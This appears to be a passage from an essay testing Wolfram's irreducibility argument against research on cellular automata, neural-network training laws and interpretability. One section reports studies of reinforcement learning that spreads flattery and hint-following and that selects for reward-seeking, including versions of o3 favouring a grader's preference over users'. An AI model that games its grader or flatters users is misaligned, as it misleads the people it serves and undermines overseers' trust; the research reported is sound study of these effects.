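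Rule 30 does obey an exact statistical law. If coin tosses set the cells of one row, every later row is statistically a row of coin tosses too. This follows because, as in Jen's proof, we can work out the row above from right to left. For any block of k cells, we can choose the two rightmost cells above it freely, and the rule then determines the remaining k. Every block of k cells therefore has exactly four predecessors of k + 2 cells. Since all blocks of k + 2 cells are equally likely in a row of coin tosses, all blocks of k cells are equally likely in the next row. We can thus predict without simulation that, on average, half the cells will be black after a million steps. This doesn't settle Wolfram's prize question about the proportion of black cells in the middle column, because there the rule starts from a single black cell.

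### Coarse rules that keep almost nothing

Many of these coarse-grainings retain so little that they hardly count as theories. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If P turns that block black and every other block of five cells white, all the coarse cells are white after one coarse step and stay white, so the coarse rule is rule 0, which turns everything white. This description of a universal computer is correct and perfectly predictable, but its only content is that the computer never produces one particular block. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge this with the words "however trivial". Song and Grochow note that a rule reduces to rule 0 exactly when there is some block it never produces. Rule 30 can produce every block, so it can't reduce to rule 0 with blocks of any size.

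The new coarse-grainings from 2020 are mostly of this sort. Of the 56 that Song and Grochow list, 32 lead to rule 0 (and to its all-black counterpart). In another 12 the coarse cells never change, in four they swap colours at every step, and in four they only move sideways. In the remaining four, a coarse cell's new colour depends on more than one coarse cell.

The examples below range from nearly empty to informative:

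| Automaton | Block size | What a coarse cell records | Behaviour of the coarse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 5 | Whether the block is 01010 | Everything turns white |
| Rule 110 | 6 | Nearly everything (63 colours for 64 blocks) | As complicated as rule 110 |
| A universal automaton by Albert and Culik | 2 | Three kinds of persistent structure | Nothing changes |
| Rule 146 | 3 | Whether the block is all black | Solid stretches shrink steadily |
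| Rule 184 | 2 | How many cells are black | Simplified traffic flow |

Albert and Culik's automaton is a better counterexample than rule 110 to the objection that coarse descriptions are empty, because its coarse description picks out structures that appear and persist. The automaton has 14 colours, and its inventors left part of its rule table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by leaving the cell unchanged in those cases, which probably made such a coarse rule easier to find. In 2004 they had also described an automaton whose cells each carry a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. The digits alone form a simple, predictable system with real content. But the letters and digits never interact, so the example shows only that an irreducible system can have a useful coarse description.

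Israeli and Goldenfeld also conclude that almost every automaton has some coarse-graining at a large enough scale. They reason that larger blocks make the table of block updates more regular for its size, and regular tables are easier to project. With blocks of four cells, for example, the table has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits in all, but the eight bits of the original rule determine the whole table. About a third of the tables that come from elementary rules with blocks of two allow a projection onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million random tables of the same size.

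This conclusion rests partly on the finding that the share of rules with a missing block approaches 100 per cent as the blocks grow. But a missing block guarantees only the nearly empty kind of coarse-graining, so in a further experiment they required P to colour exactly half the blocks black. The success rate still rose as the rule tables became more regular.

This reasoning doesn't directly apply to trained systems, because it depends on every cell following the same short rule. A 50 × 50 rule array contains 2,500 separate choices of rule, and a large neural network has many more weights than that. Such systems can contain far more detail that doesn't average out at a larger scale. A coarser description would have to rely on some regularity that came from training or the data.

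### Three tests for a pocket

People can build a science on a pocket of reducibility only if it exists, they can find it, and it concerns something they care about.

The easiest test to pass is whether pockets of reducibility exist. Wolfram expects them in every irreducible system, and the quotation site Quotewise attributes to him the claim that there are infinitely many. This is provable for rule 30, since infinitely many of its diagonals repeat, but nobody can use those diagonals to quickly find the millionth cell of the middle column. Even infinitely many pockets can leave out what people want to know, so the number of pockets doesn't determine whether a general science is possible.

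Finding a pocket may be very hard even if it exists. For blocks of four cells, testing every projection took Song and Grochow about 16.7 billion comparisons, which their improved method cut to about 79 million. In their trials, the improved method's work grew roughly tenfold with each extra cell in the block. Song and Grochow ask whether the problem is NEXP-complete, which means as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. If it is, some brute-force searching is probably unavoidable. Scientists seldom search through all possible descriptions, though. They could measure the pressure of a gas long before they knew about molecules, because a gauge does the averaging. Researchers can record every internal value of a trained network, but they have no comparable instrument for identifying which combinations of values matter.

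Whether a pocket is useful depends partly on what people care about. In rule 184, a black cell can represent a car that moves right whenever the space in front of it is empty. Grouping the cells into blocks of two gives coarse cells that distinguish empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which a driver would want to know about. The missing block of rule 110 is just as real, but of little use to anyone. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of description is both objective and subjective, since the system determines which projections are valid and the observer chooses among them.

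A gas passes all three tests, and so would a law that predicted how well a trained network performs. It is less clear whether any pocket passes the third test when people care about how a network reaches its answers. Wolfram raises this doubt with his comparison to an EEG.

### Why limited observers see laws

Wolfram argues that which pockets of reducibility people notice depends on what kind of observers they are. *Observer Theory* traces the core laws of twentieth-century physics to two features of human observers, that they can do only a limited amount of computation and that they believe they persist through time. *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* applies this idea to the law that disorder tends to increase. If all the molecules of a gas start in one corner of a box, they soon spread out into an arrangement that looks random. The arrangement still contains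 the information that they came from the corner, but recovering it would take more computation than a human observer can do. Wolfram adds that other observers, or people with better technology, might see things differently.

This account makes irreducibility part of the reason why laws appear, but the pressure law doesn't need it. Suppose the molecules of a gas never collided with one another. Each would bounce between the walls at a constant speed, and you could find its position at any time by multiplying its speed by the time, dividing by twice the length of the box, and using the remainder. This gas would be reducible in every detail. It would still spread out from a corner if its molecules had different speeds, and the calculation at the start of this section would still give its pressure. A simple large-scale law can therefore hold whether the behaviour underneath is reducible or irreducible,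 so evidence that a network computes irreducibly wouldn't show that it lacks such laws.

The parts of a trained system aren't interchangeable, which is a better reason for doubt. Swapping the places and speeds of two molecules in a gas leaves the pressure the same, but swapping the rules of two elements in a rule array may change the array's answer. Averages over many elements can obey laws in both systems, but an average over the rule array may leave out the arrangement that produces the answer.

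### Explanation without prediction

Philosophers have studied the link between irreducibility and explanation under the name "weak emergence". *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rule for the system's parts and the system's external conditions. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, also by Bedau, equates this with Wolfram's computational irreducibility.

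Bedau's main example is Conway's Game of Life. In this automaton, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off gliders, which are small shapes that travel diagonally. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and as far as anyone knew when he wrote, the only way to find this out was to run it.

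Small changes to the rule produce systems that are easier to describe. Bedau reports that if survival requires exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few isolated shapes that stay still or blink. If birth and survival both require exactly two, nearly every pattern grows into a spreading, disordered mass. In both systems, finding the final arrangement of cells still takes a simulation, so both show weak emergence by his definition, but each has a simple general law. These laws come from watching many runs, so an untested starting pattern might break them, but nobody has to derive them from the rule to use them.

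Bedau also distinguishes two ways that six evenly spaced gliders can appear. In one, a messy pattern happens to send them out, and the only explanation is the full history of all the cells involved. In the other, they come from a glider gun, a pattern that fires gliders at regular intervals. The cell histories also account for this stream, but the gun is a shorter explanation. The histories leave out the important facts that the gun would have fired six more gliders just like these if something had destroyed the first six, and that a gun built from different cells could have produced the same stream.

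Wolfram in effect likens trained systems to the messy pattern, which merely happens to do the right thing. The automata he evolved to balance their colours suggest that training can produce both kinds of pattern. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* (2020) draws a similar distinction in defining weak emergence. It argues that a weakly emergent system must require simulation and that its large-scale states must also have a compressed description.

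An explanation can also work without predicting most of the details. In another of Bedau's examples, a transit strike puts so many extra cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. Nobody could have predicted which car would block which. But traffic above a critical density jams no matter which cars are on the road, and this explains the delay better than a list of every car's movements would.

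A simulation can also predict an outcome without making it intelligible, and Bedau remarks that derivations by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can run it on a faster computer and get its answer before the original does, without understanding how the network arrived at it. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues more generally that computational irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability.

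Wolfram could reply that the traffic explanation relies on a pocket of reducibility, since the jam is predictable from the density of cars even though their individual movements are not. That is correct, but it weakens the third premise. A theory then needs shortcuts only to the features it is about, and the rest of the system can be irreducible. This weaker premise is plausible, but it rules out a general theory of machine learning only if no suitable features exist. Whether they do is an empirical question. The obvious candidates are quantities that, like traffic density, determine some important behaviour of a network regardless of its individual weights.

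## Mathematical laws of neural network training

Simon and colleagues argue that researchers have already found many such quantities in the training of neural networks. If so, and if the findings fit together, the fourth premise of Wolfram's argument is false for training, even if nobody can explain the inside of any single network. They rest their case on existing research, which they group under five heads:

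1. simplified networks whose whole course of training follows from a formula;
2. limits, such as infinite width, in which individual details stop mattering;
3. simple laws that connect measured quantities, such as loss and network size;
4. rules for setting hyperparameters, which are the numbers engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate;
5. behaviour that recurs across very different networks and data.

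They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments could refute, but say it "should not aim to describe everything", since a map showing every detail of the world would be as big as the world. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially built systems. Wolfram's rule arrays are deliberately small, so he and they could both be right about the systems they study.

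Diffusion models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Wolfram compares a trained system to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, but if training merely kept whatever happened to work, different architectures should produce different pictures. The similarity suggests that the data and the training method determine much of the result, although the networks may still compute it in different ways.

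### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without activation functions. Its layers still affect how it learns, because its output depends on products of weights. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions for how these weights change during training, given uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that suit the task.

Their solution splits the task into separate components. Each component links certain inputs to certain outputs, and its strength s depends on how strongly the two are correlated in the data. In a table of the properties of living things, for instance, the strongest component might distinguish plants from animals, and a weaker one might distinguish birds from fish.

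For one component in a network with two layers, we need only two weights, w₁ and w₂. The network has learned the component when their product a = w₁w₂ equals s. If the loss is ½(s − a)² and the training steps are very small, gradient descent gives

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. Both w₁² and w₂² grow at the rate 2w₁w₂(s − a)/τ, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and the product rule gives

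τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

If a starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·E / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = exp(2st/τ)

At first a grows slowly, because its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is still small. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half of s when E = s/a₀ − 1, at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.01, the network has half learned a component of strength 4 at about 0.75τ, and one of strength 1 at about 2.3τ. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 4 per cent of its final value. Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the two half-learning times, which are about 1.3τ and 4.6τ when a₀ = 0.0001.

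The loss therefore falls in steps, with a flat stretch before the network learns each new component. This may be why Wolfram's loss curves have flat stretches and sudden drops, though his networks aren't linear. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training strengthen this tendency.

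The formula replaces any number of training steps with one exponential, so this is a real pocket of reducibility. It is less clear whether it concerns anything people care about, because the trained network is a single linear map, which nobody would have thought irreducible. The result matters for machine learning only as far as the order of learning carries over to more capable networks, and so far theorists have shown this precisely only in special cases.

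The flat stretches also suggest why training seldom gets stuck. When w₁ and w₂ are both zero, the gradient is zero and training stops, even though the loss would fall if both weights grew together. This is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) explains why saddle points far outnumber bad minima in large networks. At a minimum, the loss must rise in every direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, a point with 20 directions would be a minimum about one time in a million, and large networks have billions of directions. Real directions aren't independent, and Ganguli says only that this intuition may play a key role. Still, it is an alternative to Wolfram's suggestion that training avoids getting stuck because the underlying processes are irreducible, since it relies on the large number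 of weights rather than on irreducibility.

### Infinitely wide networks

Another simplification is to keep the activation functions but make the layers infinitely wide. Suppose the output is c times the sum of the values of n neurons. Moving a weight by δ changes the output by about cδ, and if the changes from all n neurons add up, the output changes by about cnδ. To change the output by 1, each weight must move by about 1/(cn). If c is 1/√n, each weight moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for a layer of 10,000 neurons and shrinks towards zero as the layer grows. If c is 1/n, each weight moves by about 1 at any width.

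With c = 1/√n, a very wide network learns while its weights hardly move. Over such short distances its output depends on the weights almost linearly, even though it is still a nonlinear function of the input. The whole course of training then depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed a little from its starting value. The kernel measures how much training on x′ moves the answer for x.

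In the earlier example with one weight, f(x) = wx, so K(x, x′) = xx′. The only training example was x = 2, and K(2, 2) = 4. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηK = 1 − 2 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.6, the same factor as before. For the input 3, which was not in the training data, K(3, 2) = 6, so each step changes the output for 3 by 1.5 times as much as the output for 2.

With many examples, the kernel becomes a table with one row and one column per example. A computer can then use linear algebra to find the result of any number of training steps, as it can for the linear models discussed earlier. Theorists can also use the kernel and the statistics of the inputs to predict the network's average error on new examples without training the network.

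The drawback of the kernel limit is that the network's internal responses to an input don't change during training. Most researchers think that real networks succeed largely because those responses do change, a process called feature learning. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel often predicts that a task needs many more examples than a real network uses. The kernel limit still has some practical relevance, since there is evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, happens close to it.

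With c = 1/n, the weights have to move, and the network learns features at any width. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed the contrast in 2019 by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied its output by a small number, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. With a large number, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

Theorists describe the feature-learning limit by tracking the distribution of the whole population of neurons rather than each neuron, much as physicists track the distribution of speeds in a gas. But in general nobody has a formula for how this distribution changes, so a computer has to solve its equations step by step. The coarser description therefore doesn't necessarily take less computation.

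The easily solved limit therefore leaves out feature learning, and the limit that includes it is hard to solve. Theorists have solved some special cases in between, such as tasks where the answer depends on only a few directions in high-dimensional data, and have proved that networks can learn such tasks from fewer examples than kernels need. Deep linear networks are linear in the data and kernel models are linear in the weights, but theorists have no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both.

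It is also unproven that real networks are close enough to any infinite limit. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, a finite network approximates an infinite one much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid in a computer simulation, and enlarging the network mainly reduces the error. They point out that the hypothesis would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit that nothing else could provide. There is also more than one infinite-depth limit. If engineers divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers, information changes smoothly from layer to layer, but if they divide it by the square root of that number, it changes more like a random walk. Transformers trained in these two ways reach different solutions, and nobody knows which limit matters more.

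### The edge of stability

Very small steps also simplify the mathematics, and the steps that engineers really use produce a regularity of their own. It concerns the sharpness S, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If x is the distance from the bottom of a valley along that direction, the loss is about ½Sx² and its slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent turns x into

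x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If S is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.02, the boundary is a sharpness of 100. At a sharpness of 90, the factor is −0.8 and the swings die out, while at 110 it is −1.2 and they grow. The one-weight model has a sharpness of 8, so its training fails when η is above 2/8 = 0.25.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary networks train at this boundary. They trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small photographs, using all the examples at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there or just above, while the loss kept falling over the long run.

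Such training succeeds, even though the formula for a simple valley predicts that it should fail, because the valley's curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the loss is ½S(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along its floor, and S(y) is the sharpness. The slope in the y direction is ½S′(y)x². Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, every swing pushes y towards places where S is smaller. When the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings die down and training tends to raise the sharpness again. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out this self-correction for general losses in 2022.

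In 2025 Cohen and colleagues used it to predict the averaged path of training, which they call a central flow. In the simplest case, with swings in a single direction, the average motion follows

−∇L − ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. This is gradient descent with an added penalty on sharpness. Along this path, the sharpness changes at the rate r − ½σ²|∇S|², where r = −∇L·∇S is how fast it would rise without the swings. At the edge of stability this rate must be zero, so

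σ² = 2r/|∇S|²

If r is 3 and |∇S|² is 600, for example, σ² is 0.01 and the typical swing is 0.1. The theory predicts both the path and the size of the swings around it. Simon and colleagues report that such flows closely match the whole course of training in realistic networks, for several training methods, as long as each step uses all the examples. Theorists haven't fully extended the flows to training that uses a random batch at each step, which is the usual practice.

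Following a central flow takes more computation than training the network, because a computer has to take many small steps and calculate ∇S at each one, so the flow isn't a shortcut in the sense of irreducibility. It still explains what the learning rate does, which is that a larger one imposes a lower limit on sharpness. This is an example from machine learning of an explanation that saves no computation, so it counts against the third premise. The limit itself, 2/η, is a shortcut because anyone can calculate it before training begins.

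The result is weakest on the test of usefulness, because few people care about sharpness for its own sake. It would be more useful if theorists knew how sharpness relates to what the network learns or how well it handles new examples, but they don't yet. They also can't explain why sharpness rises, except in deep linear networks, where they have proved that it does.

### Scaling laws

The regularity that engineers rely on most is the scaling law for loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in the form

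L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits the loss of language models with the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e^(−1.94), or 14 per cent. Doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by about a fifth.

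This law is the strongest result in the theory of training by the three tests for a pocket of reducibility: it exists, a few small training runs are enough to find it, and companies care a great deal about what it predicts. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted one number, the final loss of GPT-4, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

The constants are less certain than the form of the law. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and obtained exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, with a remaining loss of 1.82. The constants also hold only for a particular family of networks and kind of data, so engineers have to measure them again for each.

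### Settings that carry over from small networks to large ones

A law for loss is of little use if engineers can't train the large network well, and testing many learning rates on it would be too expensive. Theorists have worked out how to transfer the best learning rate from a small network, by writing it as

η = η₀ · width^c

and asking which exponent c makes networks of different widths train alike. For the inner layers of a network, we can find c with a short calculation. A neuron there adds up n weighted inputs. Adam, a common training method for large models, moves each weight by roughly η at every step, however small its gradient. If those moves line up with the inputs, the neuron's sum changes by about nη. To keep that change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n, so c is −1. If the best rate for a network of width 256 is 0.01, the inner layers of a network 32 times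 as wide need about 0.0003.

This is part of a set of rules called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which also includes the 1/n output scaling that makes feature learning possible. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used μP to choose the settings for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters by testing a model with 40 million. The search took about 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once. In their experiments the best value of η₀ stayed nearly constant as the network grew, whereas under the standard rules the best learning rate kept falling.

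Similar rules cover the batch size, the number of examples used at each step. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training nearly the same. For methods like Adam, theorists argue that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

Simon and colleagues compare this work to the Reynolds number, which an engineer can calculate from the width of a pipe and the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid. The engineer can then predict whether the flow will be turbulent without predicting the turbulent motion itself. Learning-rate transfer is a pocket of reducibility of the same kind, and it is clearly useful. But the theory behind it is incomplete. The proofs cover the limit of infinite network width, whereas engineers need the best learning rate to stop changing much at ordinary widths. It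 usually does, and there is some evidence that this is because a few statistics of the weight matrices converge quickly as width increases.

### Predictions the theory can't yet make

A science of training should predict the exponents in a scaling law before anyone trains a network. Simon and colleagues say no theory can do this reliably across realistic settings. Most proposed explanations trace the exponents to structure in the data, but the architecture and training method may matter too.

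In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues used two statistics of text to predict how loss falls with more data in language models whose performance is limited by data. The first is the correlation between tokens n places apart, which falls roughly like n^(−p). In a text of D tokens, accidental correlations have a size of about 1/√D, so a model can pick out real ones only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2p)). The second is the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it, which falls towards its minimum like n^(−q). Substituting the maximum distance for n, the part of the loss that more data could remove should fall like D^(−q/(2p)). If p were 1 and q were 0.5, for example, it would fall like D^(−0.25).

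Anyone can measure p and q without training a network, so this is a real prediction. The argument doesn't cover the exponent for network size, or data such as images. Ganguli writes that a theoretical explanation of data scaling laws for language models has emerged "only recently". Simon and colleagues, who cite Cagnetta's work, say progress has begun but still consider the general problem open.

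No learning method can succeed on every possible kind of data, so a general theory of training also has to describe the data on which training works. Some statistical regularities appear in many kinds of data. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and images and sounds have similar structure at many scales. But nobody has a general theory of which of these regularities a network uses, and in what order.

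A model's abilities are also harder to forecast than its loss. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row. If the chance of getting each one right rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of completing the task rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. A smooth improvement in the loss can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Forecasters could allow for this by predicting the chance for each token, but in 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified another problem in multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how much probability the model assigns to each of the wrong options, which is hard to infer from the overall loss.

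### From loss to behaviour

Companies usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can also change behaviour that the grader never scores. Several papers from 2026 try to describe such changes with equations borrowed from evolutionary biology.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the model's possible answers as a population. Each answer has a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω. The average of the trait then changes by

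ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive if training favours answers that have the trait. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are flattering, and one training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.5 and of every other answer by 0.875. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises to 30 per cent. The equation is the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. A second term appears if the score of a given answer can change, as it may when researchers measure the trait inside the network.

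A test of the equation used a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the hint. Each question had four options, so following a hint that was right half the time earned rewards more often than guessing. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely accounted for this change throughout training.

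That agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because the equation is a mathematical identity and has to hold apart from sampling errors. The equation also can't forecast anything by itself, because computing ω requires the model produced by the next training step. The experiment does show that researchers can measure the pressure on a trait in practice and that a trait can spread without being rewarded.

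The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further and makes forecasts from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It uses the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of answers that show it. In the simplest case these rise by a fixed amount at every step:

log-odds after t steps = log-odds at the start + κηg·t

The share π of answers that show a behaviour changes during training as dπ/dt = κηg·π(1 − π), where κη is a constant of the training method and the advantage g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's average reward lies above that of the alternatives. The equation for a component in a deep linear network has the same form, so both follow the same S-shaped curve. If the log-odds of a behaviour rise by 0.05 per step, it takes about 92 steps to go from 1 per cent of answers to half of them, and about 44 steps if it starts at 10 per cent.

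The developers fitted the constant to a single training run and compared the predictions with the results of 318 runs. They report that the method accurately predicted how much changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. The method is a shortcut to predicting something people care about, but it works only for behaviour that somebody has thought to measure and that already occurs often enough to be counted.

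Reinforcement learning may also have a shortcut at the level of the weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning comes from one part of the change in each weight matrix, the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this part needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It also changes along a nearly straight line during training, so the final weights can be estimated from an early stretch. In the paper's later version, Yuchen and colleagues tested this on 13 models and 10 training methods. Training became up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. The straight line would be a shortcut if it held over ever longer runs, though a constant speedup of 2.5 times is not one.

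Other theorists want to predict which kinds of strategy training will favour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents learning to move around a small grid will progress from simple strategies that do badly to complex ones that do well. In the experiments, the agents progressed in sudden stages, with performance improving sharply as a measure of the strategy's complexity rose.

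Reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and aims for that, is a strategy of particular concern in language models. *Physics of RL* studies it in a toy model. Training can reinforce reward-seeking in every environment, whereas a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking, even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between the conditions where reward-seeking wins out and those where the tricks do is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

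In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop the idea into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It too predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. They tested the framework on several versions of reinforcement learning.

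*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also provides some evidence from a large commercial model, OpenAI's o3, at four points in a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. This result agrees with the prediction that reinforcement learning can select for reward-seeking, but the study compares amounts of training, so it doesn't test the claim about variety.

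### What aggregate laws leave out

Wolfram could accept nearly all of these results and still reply, as in his comparison with an EEG, that they may reveal nothing about how a network processes information. This objection is strongest against scaling laws, because two networks with the same loss could process information in entirely different ways and the same formula would fit both. It also applies to the equations for traits, which can predict how often a model will flatter its users but don't explain how the network produces the flattery.

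Simon and colleagues don't answer this argument directly. Their section on sceptics covers five objections, including the decades of failed attempts at a theory and the complexity of language models, but not irreducibility. The closest one to this argument is that small-scale theories can't capture high-level behaviour. They reply that high-level behaviour needs to be studied at several levels, and concede that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to explain what a network's computations mean.

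They do have evidence that some laws concern what a network represents as well as how well it performs. One of these, the neural feature ansatz, links the first layer of a trained network to the function the network computes:

W₁ᵀW₁ is roughly proportional to the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

W₁ is the table of first-layer weights, and ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The first layer amplifies the features of the input that matter most to the answer. The law is inexact, and theorists have only partly explained it, but it often predicts the most important directions accurately. It identifies which information the network uses, which an EEG does not do for a brain.

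Another regularity appears late in training, in the last hidden layer of networks that sort inputs into classes. The layer gives nearly the same response to every example of a class, and the average responses for the different classes are equally far apart. With three classes, these averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have shown that this arrangement minimises the usual loss when training also slightly penalises large weights. This pocket of reducibility covers how the network represents its answer, but not the steps by which it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

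The results are also connected. The calculation that separates feature learning from the kernel limit also underlies the transfer of learning rates. Deep linear networks show both learning in stages and the rise in sharpness that leads to the edge of stability. Kernel models also produce scaling laws. But no single set of principles yields all of these results for a realistic network, and theorists still disagree about which limits and which statistics of the data a unified theory should start from.

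The fourth premise is therefore already doubtful for training. Theorists can predict some quantities that engineers care about with far less computation than a full training run, and can explain others without saving any computation. These results do little to weaken Wolfram's narrower claim that there is no general account of how trained networks process information. The laws of training constrain what a network represents in its first and last layers, but they explain little of the computation in between.

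## Explaining what a single trained network does

Wolfram's fourth premise is strongest for the computation inside a network, which the laws of training mostly don't explain. He holds that a trained system merely happens to work. The most direct way to test this view is to take a trained system apart, and researchers have done this for a few small networks.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero at 113, as the hours do at 24 on a 24-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, without giving it a method for working them out. They then used its weights and internal values to identify the method it had learned.

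The network arranges the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On one of its circles, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, further round than the one before. The sum 100 + 50 then goes as follows:

1. Leaving out whole turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50.
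2. It combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. A similar identity gives the sine.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 210.3°. The number 37 also lies at 210.3°, so it scores 1, the maximum.

The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because 113 numbers take up exactly 14 full turns.

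One circle doesn't separate the answers well. Eight steps make almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5, while 45 scores about 1.4 and 38 about −2.

People can see patterns in almost anything, so the researchers tested this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. When they removed everything from the output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the parts outside the algorithm had been slightly harming performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially. When they blocked only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss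 rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 (ln 113) that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is a narrative explanation, in Wolfram's sense, of a network trained by gradient descent rather than designed by a person. It covers nearly everything that matters to the network's answer, but it is incomplete because the other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well.

The network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on new sums stayed low for about 10,000 rounds of training before rising sharply, a delayed jump known as grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could see the rotation mechanism growing from about round 1,400, long before the jump. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, and it happened only with weight decay, a steady pressure towards small weights, or some similar constraint. A table of memorised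 answers is a solution that merely works, and this extra constraint removed it, much as stricter goals removed the irreducible behaviour from Wolfram's later automata. The researchers understood the mechanism but still couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### Different runs, different algorithms

Other networks solve the same problem in other ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, called the Clock. Others used a method that nobody had described before, called the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

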